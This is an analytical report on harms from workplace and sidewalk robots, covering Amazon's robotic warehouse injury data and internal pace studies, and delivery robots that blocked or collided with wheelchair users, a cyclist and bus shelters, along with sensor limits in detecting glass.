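Much of the difference between Reveal's findings and those of Burtch and colleagues comes from how they define a serious injury. A worker moved to light duty with a strained back has a serious injury by Reveal's definition and a non-severe one by theirs. Across Amazon in 2020, lost-time injuries were 44% of the injuries Reveal would call serious, according to figures from *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of Amazon's reports to OSHA by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions. If a traditional warehouse had that mix, a 40% fall in lost-time injuries and a 77% rise in the others would raise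 serious injuries, as Reveal defines them, by about 25%. Reveal also found an increase, but one twice as large. Different years, sites and statistical adjustments could account for the rest.

Different definitions of injury can't explain the conflict between Reveal's finding and Amazon's figures for 2022. Recordable injuries include all those that Reveal calls serious, plus cases that needed medical treatment but no time off or change of duties. Those extra cases were only about 5% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2022, so it is hard to see how the recordable injury rate could be 15% lower at robotic sites while the serious injury rate was 50% higher.

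That leaves two main explanations. Robotic sites may have improved between 2019 and 2022, for example because Amazon redesigned workstations to reduce bending and reaching. Or the two comparisons may involve different kinds of warehouses, since Reveal compared sites that ship similar goods, whereas Amazon compared its robotic sites with "non-robotics sites" in general. If the non-robotic sites included warehouses full of bulky goods, they could have more injuries for reasons unrelated to robots. Amazon published no breakdown by type of site, so its figures are weaker evidence than a like-for-like comparison.

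### Injuries that cost no workdays

Amazon's US rate of lost-time injuries, which it describes as "the most serious injuries", fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023, according to a company statement. But this rate depends partly on what a company does with workers after they are hurt. A picker's wrist injury counts as a lost-time injury if she stays home, but not if Amazon gives her a desk job the next day.

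Reveal found that in 2019 Amazon's safety team started a "temporary light duty" programme to "drastically reduce" the lost-time rate. Some injured workers labelled photographs to train Amazon's software, and others were lent to charities. The safety director for robotic warehouses wrote that the programme could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%. Lost-time injuries did fall that year, but injuries leading to restricted work rose by as much. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Light duty can still be better for the worker, who keeps her regular pay.

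The union coalition's data show how much the choice of measure matters. Each daily total below is the coalition's count of days divided by its count of full-time workers.

| Per 100 full-time Amazon workers in the US | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries with days off | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Injuries with light duty only | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| All recordable injuries | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Days off work | 122 | 32 |
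| Days on light duty | 215 | 260 |

Days off work fell by 73%, but days off and days on light duty combined fell by only 13%. The comparison slightly understates Amazon's improvement, because injuries were unusually low in the first months of the pandemic in 2020. The figures also cover all of Amazon's warehouse and logistics sites, including those without robots.

The Nation (2024) reported that 5.1 injuries per 100 workers led to light duty at Amazon, against 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon responded that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report injuries under different codes.

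Moving injured workers to light duty also affects the comparison of 141 warehouses, because it means the same injury is counted as non-severe instead of severe. If robotic sites did this more than traditional ones, the 40% fall in severe injuries and the 77% rise in non-severe ones both partly reflect how Amazon handled injured workers. The light-duty programme began in 2019, so it could have affected only the last two of the study's five years, and it would not explain why strains rose at times of peak demand.

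### Project Elderwand's limit on picks

Amazon also did its own studies of the link between pace and injury. The main public account of them is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. It draws on interviews with 135 workers who answered the committee's call and on 285 documents from Amazon. The company withheld many other documents that the staff asked for, so the account has gaps.

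In about 2021, Project Elderwand studied how many times a picker at a robotic site could repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back became excessive. The team set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after two half-hour breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift and could exceed 3,000 at some sites. The team also estimated that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%.

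The staff report repeats Elderwand's estimate that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as sprains and strains, by 19.1%. That is the same percentage as the cut in picks, from 2,398 to 1,940, and it does not fit the other figures. At 0.7% to 0.9% per 100 items, removing those 458 picks would reduce risk by only about 3% to 4%.

The larger figure would be right if risk were proportional to the number of picks, but then each 100 picks would carry about 4.2% of the current risk, roughly five times the stated amount. The numbers could also agree if Elderwand used percentage points and the starting risk was about 17% to 22%, but the published extracts don't give a baseline. An Elderwand passage quoted in a footnote instead gives 19.1% as the amount by which average picks exceeded the limit, which is actually 23.6%. Most likely, someone calculated the reduction in picks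 and labelled it a reduction in risk.

The discrepancy affects how good the limit looks as a policy. To ship the same number of items under the limit, Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts. If the limit lowers each picker's risk by only 3% to 4%, total injuries rise by almost a fifth because more people are picking. If risk is proportional to picks, the total stays the same. The limit reduces total injuries only if risk climbs steeply beyond some number of picks. Elderwand's calculations of back strain suggest that such a threshold may exist, but its stated figure of 0.7% to 0.9% doesn't show one.

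Amazon never imposed the limit. The Elderwand team proposed enforcing it by changing the software that showed pickers hourly prompts to stretch or breathe, so that it would stop assigning work to anyone who was going too fast. Amazon approved a small trial. Its planners expected too few participants to measure any effect on injuries, and they judged success by the disruption to operations. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. Under questioning, an Amazon witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled the work. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about the limit itself. The Senate HELP Committee's staff point out that Amazon could have lowered its expected rates instead. Several pickers told the staff they were expected to pick 350 items an hour, 62% above the limit.

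### Project Soteria

Project Soteria began after Amazon's injury rates unexpectedly fell 40% below their 2019 level in early 2020. Because of the pandemic, the company had stopped monitoring work rates, paused discipline for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. To find out which changes had helped, Soteria's analysts studied 42 variables covering about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

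The team found that injuries rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness. Each extra 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team recommended keeping the pause on discipline and testing more generous time off. According to its August 2020 report, leaders rejected these ideas in favour of ones that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

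The analysts then turned to maximising the pick rate while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. They calculated that pickers at robotic sites could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries. This would require full staffing, far more unpaid time off and many more written warnings, although the same report linked warnings to injuries. The formula includes injuries only as a limit, so it gives no value to preventing another injury once the likelihood is below the threshold.

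Amazon tested or adopted some safety proposals. In 2020 it narrowed its automatic warnings from the slowest 5% of workers to the slowest 3%, but it later went back to 5%. In a 2021 trial at a warehouse in Washington State, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in another job, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. The average pick rate initially fell from 300 an hour to 260 but ended above 300. The size of the effect is uncertain because the trial was short and covered one site, but the results suggest that some safety measures reduce output only slightly. The staff found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, though the company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation. In an earlier rotation trial that Reveal described, half the sites stopped rotation for Prime Week in 2019 "despite the considerable benefits".

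Soteria also proposed making the robots wait 10 to 15 seconds before bringing the next shelf, about as long as the average picker in the Elderwand data spent on one item. Before trying this, Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might already be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". It recommended against the trial, and Amazon dropped it.

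Neither analysis settles the question. The pandemic changed orders, staffing and working conditions at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate one cause. Workers may also get written warnings because pain has already slowed them down, so Soteria's finding doesn't prove that warnings cause injuries. Core AI's analysis has a similar problem, because injured workers slow down and then appear in the data as slow workers who got injured. Core AI acknowledged this and noted that it could not follow individuals over time. It also had no data on the rates workers were told to meet. Fast workers may well be healthier than slow ones, but that wouldn't show how raising the target affects either group.

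### Amazon's reply

Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions. It calls Soteria outdated and inaccurate, and says its economists found the methods flawed and it never used the work. It describes Elderwand as an ordinary test of a safety idea that did not work. Amazon also says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves, so the vast majority of workers can meet them.

Amazon argues more broadly that if the committee's theory were right, injuries would rise as the company got faster, but that they fell over five years in which deliveries sped up. Amazon attributes the faster delivery to storing goods closer to customers and removing steps from the supply chain. If that is the reason, delivery speed is a poor measure of how many items a picker handles in an hour, and the comparison doesn't test the committee's claim.

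Amazon's strongest evidence comes from Washington State, where the labour department had cited the company for ergonomic hazards, including one violation it called wilful. After six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* also reports the dismissal, and Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. Evidence that persuaded Senate staff was not enough for a judge who had heard experts. However, the department had to prove its case, so the ruling is not a finding that the pace is safe.

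However, the timing casts doubt on Amazon's account of Soteria. Leaders turned down its first recommendations in 2020, and the reason recorded at the time was productivity, with no mention of flawed methods. Core AI did not review the project until 2022.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Amazon set a goal of halving its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated that Amazon's overall US rate in 2024 was 6.0 per 100 workers, well above the target of 3.3. Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that employ at least 1,000 people, because its own average about 1,400. But Amazon accounts for 79% of employment in warehouses of that size, so the comparison group is mostly Amazon itself.

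Injuries still rose around big sales. The coalition counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, up from 770 the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. These counts aren't adjusted for hours worked, so overtime and extra staff account for some of the increase.

Amazon's own figures for 2025 are more encouraging. The recordable rate in its US warehouses fell by 16% in a year while the lost-time rate stayed flat, so this time the improvement was in injuries that a lost-time measure doesn't count. Amazon credits better design and robots that do more of the lifting, but its figures don't separate robotic sites from others. Its US delivery and courier sites improved by 19%. If the overall rate fell by about as much, it would be near 5 per 100 workers, still about 50% above the target.

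In August 2026 OSHA extended its national warehouse inspection programme by five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at an Amazon warehouse in New York won a state safety investigation. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reported the 77% finding again in October, but no newer study has repeated the comparison using current robots and workstations.

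### An error or a choice?

The robots' objective is to deliver shelves quickly, and nothing suggests they fail at it. The harm depends on a second target, the number of items Amazon expects a person to pick from those shelves. Robots that delivered shelves perfectly would not help a picker who has to handle 350 items an hour, and might bring her the shelves even faster. If pace causes some of the injuries, as the peak-season comparison and the job-rotation trials suggest, then Amazon misspecified its own objective as operator.

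The injuries seem at first to have resulted from an honest mistake. A former senior safety manager told Reveal that Amazon "vastly underestimated" the robots' effect on workers and realised within a year or two that there was a problem. By 2020 that explanation no longer works, because Amazon had received OSHA's warning and its own analysts' findings, and its leaders asked for safety measures that would not slow the work. From then on, the company was also knowingly trading safety for speed. After 2022 its leaders could cite Core AI's contrary analysis, though that analysis had not informed their earlier decisions.

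The remedy depends partly on whether the company already knew about the problem. An engineer who learns that a robot vacuum smears pet waste can add a penalty for that to its objective, because her employer wants the problem fixed. Amazon's safety staff had identified the problem and proposed fixes, but they could not change the pick rate, and the leaders who could had reasons not to. Fines gave those leaders little reason to reconsider. OSHA's maximum for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024, and its proposed penalties for more than 50 violations by Amazon over two years totaled less than $300,000, an average of under $6,000 each.

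## Delivery robots that block or hit people on the sidewalk

Unlike Amazon's pickers, who work for the company whose robots set their pace, most people who meet a delivery robot on the sidewalk have no connection with the company that runs it. The robot protects them mainly by stopping when something is in the way or its software can't determine how to proceed. This prevents many collisions, but a stopped robot can endanger someone who needs the space it occupies.

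### A robot on a curb cut

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, in her power wheelchair. A Starship Technologies food delivery robot stood on the far side in the curb cut, the ramp between road and sidewalk. She assumed it would move before she reached it, but it was still there, about three inches from the edge, as the walk signal ran out. She forced her chair up the curb beside the ramp, which hurt and could have left her stuck halfway. She recounts the incident in Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues' *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (2021).

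Ackerman told The Pitt News that Starship's robots wait in the ramp before they cross (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). This one did not cross when the other pedestrians did, and it isn't clear why. Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, told TribLive that another Starship robot idling in a curb cut had once held her up for three cycles of the traffic lights.

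The university paused the tests, and the robots returned four days later. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that Starship changed its software before the robots returned, but does not specify the change. According to Ackerman, the company apologised for a bug, then retracted the apology the next day and said it was happy that she had got around the robot. Strangers online attacked her for "whining" because no car had hit her.

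### How a sidewalk robot decides to stop

Several times a second, a sidewalk robot detects the people and vehicles around it, estimates their speeds and distances, and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A spokeswoman for Avride, another robot maker, described these steps in remarks that KFYO quotes. In a typical design, the planner then compares possible movements, including standing still, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

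cost(a) = C × P(contact | a) + D × delay(a)

Here P is the predicted chance that movement a brings the robot into contact with someone, C is the penalty the engineers assign to each contact, and D is the penalty for each second lost.

A further rule usually overrides this sum and makes the robot stop, its default safe action, if the predictions are too uncertain or a person is too close. Almost anything unfamiliar can trigger a stop. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, reports a Serve Robotics co-founder's story of a robot that froze in front of somebody's pet goat. Serve, an Uber spinoff, estimates that its robots can handle over 80% of their surroundings alone. When a scene is ambiguous, they ask a human supervisor for guidance, according to Sherwood News. Serve also has "robot wranglers" on the ground to help stuck machines,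 the Miami Herald reports.

Stopping is a good default for a caged factory robot because nobody else needs the floor it stands on. It is also easy to build, since the robot can brake without identifying what it has detected. On a sidewalk, a stopped robot may block people who need the space. The formula also counts only contact with the robot, so it leaves out the danger to Ackerman, which came from cars.

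### What standing still can cost

Suppose a robot is waiting in a curb cut when a wheelchair user reaches the ramp from the road, with the walk signal about to end. The numbers here are invented. The engineers set the penalty for bumping into a person at 1,000 points. If the robot stays put, the chance that somebody bumps into it is one in 10,000. If it reverses out of the ramp, the chance of a bump rises to one in 1,000, and the delay adds a penalty of half a point. While the wheelchair user is stuck in the road, a car has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting her, which would be as bad as 500 bumps.

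| | Bump | Delay | Robot's total | Traffic | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the ramp | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 50 | 50.1 |
| Reverse out of it | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The robot stays because its formula penalizes reversing 15 times as heavily as staying. If the formula included the risk from traffic, the penalty for staying would be more than 30 times the penalty for reversing. Reversing would still be better even if that risk were 30 times smaller.

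A robot often can't tell whether the person in front of it needs the ramp. If the probability that she does is p, the expected penalty for staying is 0.1 + 50p points, and reversing is better whenever p is above about 3%. So a robot on a ramp should get out of the way when it is unsure, which is the opposite of the usual default. Better still, it could wait a metre to one side of the ramp from the start. The robot would need a map of the curb cuts and a rule about where to stop, but it wouldn't have to recognise wheelchairs.

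In the invented case, a robot with perfect sensing would still have stayed on the ramp if it used this formula, so the failure is a specification error. The real case is harder to classify. If a bug kept the Starship robot from crossing, as the company's first apology suggests, that was an ordinary fault. But if Ackerman was right about where the robots wait, someone chose the waiting place without accounting for people who need the ramp, and that is a specification error even if there was also a bug.

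There was also a gap in oversight. Ackerman knew exactly what was wrong but couldn't move the robot. A remote operator might have been able to move it, but would have had only seconds to notice the problem and act.

### What disabled pedestrians and engineers told researchers

Ackerman is the second author of the study that reports her account, so the study does not independently confirm what happened. She and her colleagues also interviewed 24 other people, including disabled residents, activists, city officials and company staff, mainly about Seattle and Pittsburgh. Most of what they heard concerned rental bikes and scooters. One wheelchair user in Seattle watched a man leave a rental bike on the ramp she needed, and she had to go into the road to reach another ramp. People block ramps too, but a company can change where all its robots wait with one software update.

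The interviews with company staff help explain why nobody had done so. One engineer told Bennett and colleagues, "It's my job to make things work", and said she was not involved in how people used the vehicles. Others said launch dates sped up the engineering and narrowed its priorities to making the vehicles function. Legislators gave the companies little reason to broaden those priorities. In 2020 Pennsylvania classed delivery robots as pedestrians and allowed them to weigh up to 550 pounds. When a state representative raised Ackerman's case at a hearing, the answer was that cities would hopefully ask for adequate operating plans. The researchers point out that cities could not override the state law.

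For *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study of sidewalk robots, researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight roboticists, then held four workshops that each paired one person from each group. All 15 worried about competing with robots for scarce sidewalk space. Three said that a robot that stops by default to let them pass may stop in their path. Steering around it takes effort and precision, especially in a manual wheelchair. Another participant thought the most important feature was a way for the robot to get off the sidewalk.

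These interviewees responded to a video and pictures, so the study is better evidence of what they expect than of how often robots cause trouble. Eighty percent were interested in using delivery robots themselves, so they were not hostile to the technology in general.

One of the roboticists said that her company always did "high impact, low effort" tasks first. She explained that a company can give accessibility low priority if it measures impact by the number of people affected. The operator's objective is then wrong, because it ranks a change that saves a minute for each of thousands of customers above one that keeps a few wheelchair users out of traffic.

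A stationary robot can also be a problem for blind pedestrians. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, described waiting with her guide dog for a robot to identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move.

### The reversing robot in Arizona

In September 2023 a Starship robot reversed into an employee of Arizona State University and knocked her down. Police watched video of the incident and found that it confirmed her account, according to The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes if one of these delivery robots* (2024). She had waited for the robot to pass and walked on before it hit her. It then drove a short distance away and reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. She reported lower back pain and had a four-inch cut on her arm.

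It is less clear whether the robot touched her a second time. The Verge reports that it did, but the passage of the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize* describes the robot only as heading toward her.

Starship said the robot hit her "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle", so it may have backed away from a car and into her. That would explain the first reversal, but not obviously the second. The planner might have detected her but rated the car as the greater danger, the robot's rear sensors might have missed her, or the planner might have predicted that she would keep waiting. Each possibility would need a different fix, and only Starship has the data to tell which one happened.

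A Starship employee told police he wanted to offer the woman insurance details and "promo codes" for the delivery service. She sued the company in July 2026. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she had been working as a parking attendant at a university garage.

### The mobility scooter in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, a Serve delivery robot repeatedly got in the way of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, as he rode his mobility scooter in West Hollywood. His video drew more than 26 million views within two weeks. Chaney and Serve agree that the robot impeded him and then stopped, and that his scooter ran into it. Chaney also alleges that the robot backed into him, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), but Serve denies that it reversed.

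Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes Serve's finding that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then detected a pedestrian nearby and stopped completely, which Serve called its "fail-safe state".

Chaney thought the blocking "seemed really intentional", but it is more likely that the robot and the rider kept moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. This can happen when the robot predicts that the scooter will pass on the left and moves right, but the rider has already steered to that side to avoid the robot. Each correction then makes the other's prediction wrong. This explanation fits Serve's statement, but the company has not publicly confirmed it.

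The full stop added a second problem, because Chaney was accelerating to get around the robot when it braked. A scooter at four miles an hour travels about 1.8 metres in the second or so a rider needs to react, so a robot that stops suddenly within that distance will probably be hit.

The swerving was a prediction error rather than an error in the objective, because a robot that predicted Chaney's path correctly would have yielded. It may have been caused by distribution shift, if Serve had built the prediction system mostly around people on foot. Nine of the 15 people in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* feared that robots would fail to navigate around them for this reason. The stop looks more like a specification error, because a rule to brake whenever somebody is near ignores whether that person can brake in time.

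### The cyclist in Jersey City

At about 5 pm on 22 October 2025, Conor Shannon was cycling home from work in a bike lane in Jersey City when he collided with an Avride robot making deliveries for Uber Eats. He suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. Sarah Ahern, who saw the crash, told News 12 that the robot pulled out directly into his path (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026). She said it then tried to turn and finish its delivery, and she blocked it with her leg.

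The rest is alleged or unknown. Despite News 12's headline, Shannon's lawyer had not filed a suit when the Miami Herald published *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026) four days later. In July, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) still described Shannon as planning to sue. The lawyer claims Avride is testing its robots on the public. Avride declined to discuss the case but said its fleet strictly follows traffic laws. Two days before the Herald's article, an Avride robot in Philadelphia entered a crosswalk against a stop signal and collided with a truck.

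The robot should have stayed at the scene after the crash, but "flee" is a misleading word for what it did. A planner scored on reaching its destination will set off again once its path is clear, unless engineers have written a rule to stay put after a collision and the robot can detect one. Avride has not said publicly whether its robot had such a rule or could detect a collision.

But stopping just before the crash would have helped little. At its top speed of five miles an hour, the robot would cross a bike lane 1.5 metres wide in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a cyclist at 15 miles an hour would travel about 4.5 metres. If the robot had braked in the lane, the cyclist could still have hit it. The robot needed to wait at the curb until the lane was clear.

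Avride had some warning of this hazard. A cyclist in Austin, Texas, sued the company over a crash in September 2024, alleging that its robot had "negligently crossed into the Plaintiff's path" (Hoodline, 2025). More recently, a delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026).

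Even official incident records can mix up such cases. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone among the harms from Serve and Coco robots in that city. Shannon had the same injuries in a crash across the country, so the summary may wrongly place his crash in Los Angeles and attribute it to those two companies.

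### Robots in front of emergency crews

Five days after Chaney's collision, somebody filmed a Serve robot in the path of a Los Angeles fire engine with its warning signals on. Soap Central reports that the robot briefly delayed the engine and then moved aside. The cause is unknown. The robot may have failed to recognise the engine, or recognised it and stopped, which is the wrong response if the robot is already in the way.

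Another video from Hollywood shows two Serve robots stopping beside police and paramedics who were helping a man. According to Futurism, one robot backed out after half a minute, while the other stayed less than a foot from the group.

Firefighters in Jersey City had the reverse problem when a delivery robot entered their work area as they were lowering a ladder. They stopped moving because they are trained to halt when something unusual happens. The robot was looking for a clear path, so the crew moved the ladder and a hose to let it through. A manager of the robots told them it would have recognised a traffic cone and stayed out, according to 1st Responder News. Even if that is true, firefighters would have to put out cones to keep the robots away.

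Remote operators can also make the wrong choice. In 2022, a Serve robot drove through a police cordon at a Los Angeles school after a bystander lifted the tape. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company said a human operator had decided to cross.

### Eight robots, one detour

On 31 August 2026 a runner in Chicago filmed Coco delivery robots filling the sidewalk. Coco apologised and blamed a "deployment error" that had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Chicago residents were already wary because two delivery robots had crashed into bus shelters in March during the city's pilot programme.

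Coco has given few details, but a hypothetical example shows how individually sensible routes can cause a jam. Suppose the usual route for eight robots is closed. One detour takes 10 minutes, plus a minute for every other robot on it, and a second takes 12 minutes, plus the same delay per robot. If each robot's planner calculates travel time for an empty sidewalk, all eight take the first detour and each needs 17 minutes. If a dispatcher sends five robots on the first detour and three on the second, each needs 14 minutes.

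The dispatcher's plan still counts only the robots' time. Five robots in a row can block a narrow sidewalk even if none is late. The operator would have to set a limit on robots per block, because no single robot's route would break it. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, 14 of the 15 participants reacted badly to a picture of several robots on a sidewalk. One said that if she met a line of them near a curb cut, she might stop even if she had something urgent to do.

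Coco says the trigger was an ordinary fault. There may also have been a specification error, but that depends on whether its software had any such limit, which is not publicly known.

### Fixes, and what the companies count

After Chaney's collision, Serve promised better navigation and an accessibility council. Its current policy, in *Our commitments to accessibility*, is that a robot will recognise wheelchairs and other mobility aids and yield or "pull off the sidewalk rather than requiring anyone to move". If it works, this is a better default than stopping on the spot. The page gives no test results, and the policy still depends on recognising the person correctly, which the prediction system failed to do in West Hollywood.

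Serve's robots also carry a customer service number in raised letters and braille. The number is useful for complaints, but someone stuck in the road has no time to call it. Some participants in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* wanted a button or voice command that would make a robot leave. Strangers could misuse such a control, though the risk would be small if it only moved the robot a metre aside.

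Coco now shares data on sidewalk obstacles with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). This could help people avoid a blocked sidewalk, but it doesn't make the robots less likely to block one.

Serious collisions seem to be rare. Starship had made more than six million deliveries by early 2024, and in spring 2026 Serve said it had completed hundreds of thousands since 2025 "without a single serious incident". Serve said this after the collision with Chaney, who said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since, so its claim depends on what it counts as serious.

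A count of collisions also leaves out people like Ackerman, whom the robot never touched. Complaints might capture such cases, but the available ones are a poor basis for estimating how often they happen. A petition against the robots in Chicago had gathered more than 1,000 incident entries by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but its signers are not a typical sample. The companies are better placed to keep count, but Starship did not answer when TribLive asked how many complaints it had received about access to sidewalks.

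## Sensors that missed the same thing: Chicago bus shelters and Amazon drones

A delivery robot can stop for an obstacle only if it or its remote operator detects the obstacle. In March 2026, two robots from different companies drove through the glass walls of Chicago bus shelters within two days. The crashes caused similar damage and injured no one, but the companies explained them differently.

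### Two crashes in two days

The first crash happened on Sunday 22 March in the West Town neighbourhood. Popular Science describes a video in which a Serve robot drives almost halfway past the shelter, then veers towards it and smashes through the glass. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three internal sensors had failed at the same moment, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. The glass was also hard to see in the robot's own video.

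Kashani called Serve's design a "Swiss cheese" approach, after a common model of safety in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. He said that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch what it missed, but in this crash all three failed.

On Tuesday 24 March, a Coco robot broke a shelter at North Avenue and Larrabee Street. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said this "was not a sensor malfunction". Dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter to get around one of its posts. Some people online had blamed a new positioning system, which its supplier had trained partly on images from Pokémon Go players. Coco told Popular Science that the cause had nothing to do with the robot's location, which fits Hansen's later account.

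Both explanations come from the companies. The city's statement, quoted in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, confirmed only that the robots had hit the glass. The time of the first crash is also uncertain, which matters a little because how visible glass is depends on the light. The owner of the security camera that filmed the crash said it happened in the morning, while the article on the laboratory's site puts it at about 4 pm, in cloudy weather like that of the second crash.

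### Why cameras and lasers miss clean glass

A lidar sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A concrete wall scatters each pulse in all directions, so some of the light comes back. Clean glass lets most of the light through and reflects the rest like a mirror, so the sensor detects the pane only if the pulse hits it almost squarely. Otherwise it measures the distance to something behind the glass, or gets no reading.

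Stereo cameras have trouble with clear panes for a different reason. They work out distance by matching details between two images, and a clear pane has no texture to match, as the robotics engineer Ashish Deelip Ghatge explained to The Food Institute. If the software then marks the pane as free space, the planner may choose a route straight through it. This could explain why the Serve robot turned into the shelter, though Serve has not said so.

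Dirt scatters light, which makes glass easier to detect. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, pointed out that bus shelters collect dirt and snow in winter, and that a rainstorm can wash a pane clear. A robot could therefore pass the same shelter safely for months and hit it after a wet night. Kumar said he did not know what had happened in Chicago, but guessed that changing light and reflections had something to do with it.

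An ultrasonic sensor times the echo of a sound pulse instead. Glass is transparent to light, but it is far denser and stiffer than air, so it reflects nearly all the sound that reaches it. *Saranga* (2026) describes tests of ultrasound on palm-sized drones facing walls of clear plastic film only about 0.02 millimetres thick. A simple ultrasonic sensor can detect that something is two metres away but not exactly where, so *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) notes that it needs a camera or laser beside it. That paper instead has a drone gently touch a suspected pane. A Roomba's bumper also detects obstacles by touch indoors, but a loaded delivery robot moving at five miles an hour has to detect the glass before it makes contact.

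Some sidewalk robots already carry ultrasonic sensors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists them along with cameras and lidar on the robots that deliver for Uber Eats in Philadelphia. Serve has not said publicly which three sensors failed in Chicago. If all three used light, the physics of glass would be enough to explain why they failed together.

### The proposal from Penn

Hopkins, Murali, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, combined the two kinds of sensor on a 280-gram drone, using an ultrasonic sensor and a time-of-flight camera, which measures depth across a whole image by timing reflected infrared light.

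Their method uses the one spot where glass returns light to the camera. Where the pane faces the camera squarely, a small bright speckle appears in the depth image, surrounded by what looks like empty space. The software first discards everything well beyond the distance the ultrasonic sensor measures, which removes objects behind the glass. It then searches for a round speckle with nothing around it and checks that the speckle persists from one image to the next. Finally, it fills the surrounding gap with the speckle's distance, adjusted for the tilt of the pane, so that the drone's planner has a solid wall in its map instead of a hole.

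In head-on tests with nothing behind the glass, the method detected the pane 96% of the time. With objects behind it, the rate fell to 80% with the ultrasonic filter on and 66% with it off. The rate fell further, to 41%, when the drone approached just five degrees off head-on with objects behind the pane, and the ultrasonic filter made no difference. In three real indoor spaces, the rates ranged from 50% to 79%, partly because stickers on some panes prevented speckles from forming.

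A robot that drives along a sidewalk beside a shelter, then turns into it, may approach the glass at a much steeper angle than five degrees. Bus shelters also have posters, timetables and people behind the glass, and Malakhi Hopkins and colleagues designed their method for small indoor drones. The results therefore don't show that it would have prevented the Chicago crashes. But a sidewalk robot has an easier task, because it can brake without an accurate map of the pane. Hopkins made this point about ultrasound after the crashes, saying that even a crude reading shows that "there is definitely something in front of you". His drone's sensor has a range of up to five metres, which a robot at five miles an hour covers in a little over two seconds.

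### How three safeguards become one

Kashani's description of three sensors covering for one another assumes that they tend to miss different things. When one condition defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose each of three sensors misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same obstacle is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that one scene in a thousand contains clean glass in poor light, and that each sensor misses it 90% of the time. Even if the sensors' misses are otherwise independent, the chance of a triple miss is

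0.001 × 0.9³ + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.00073

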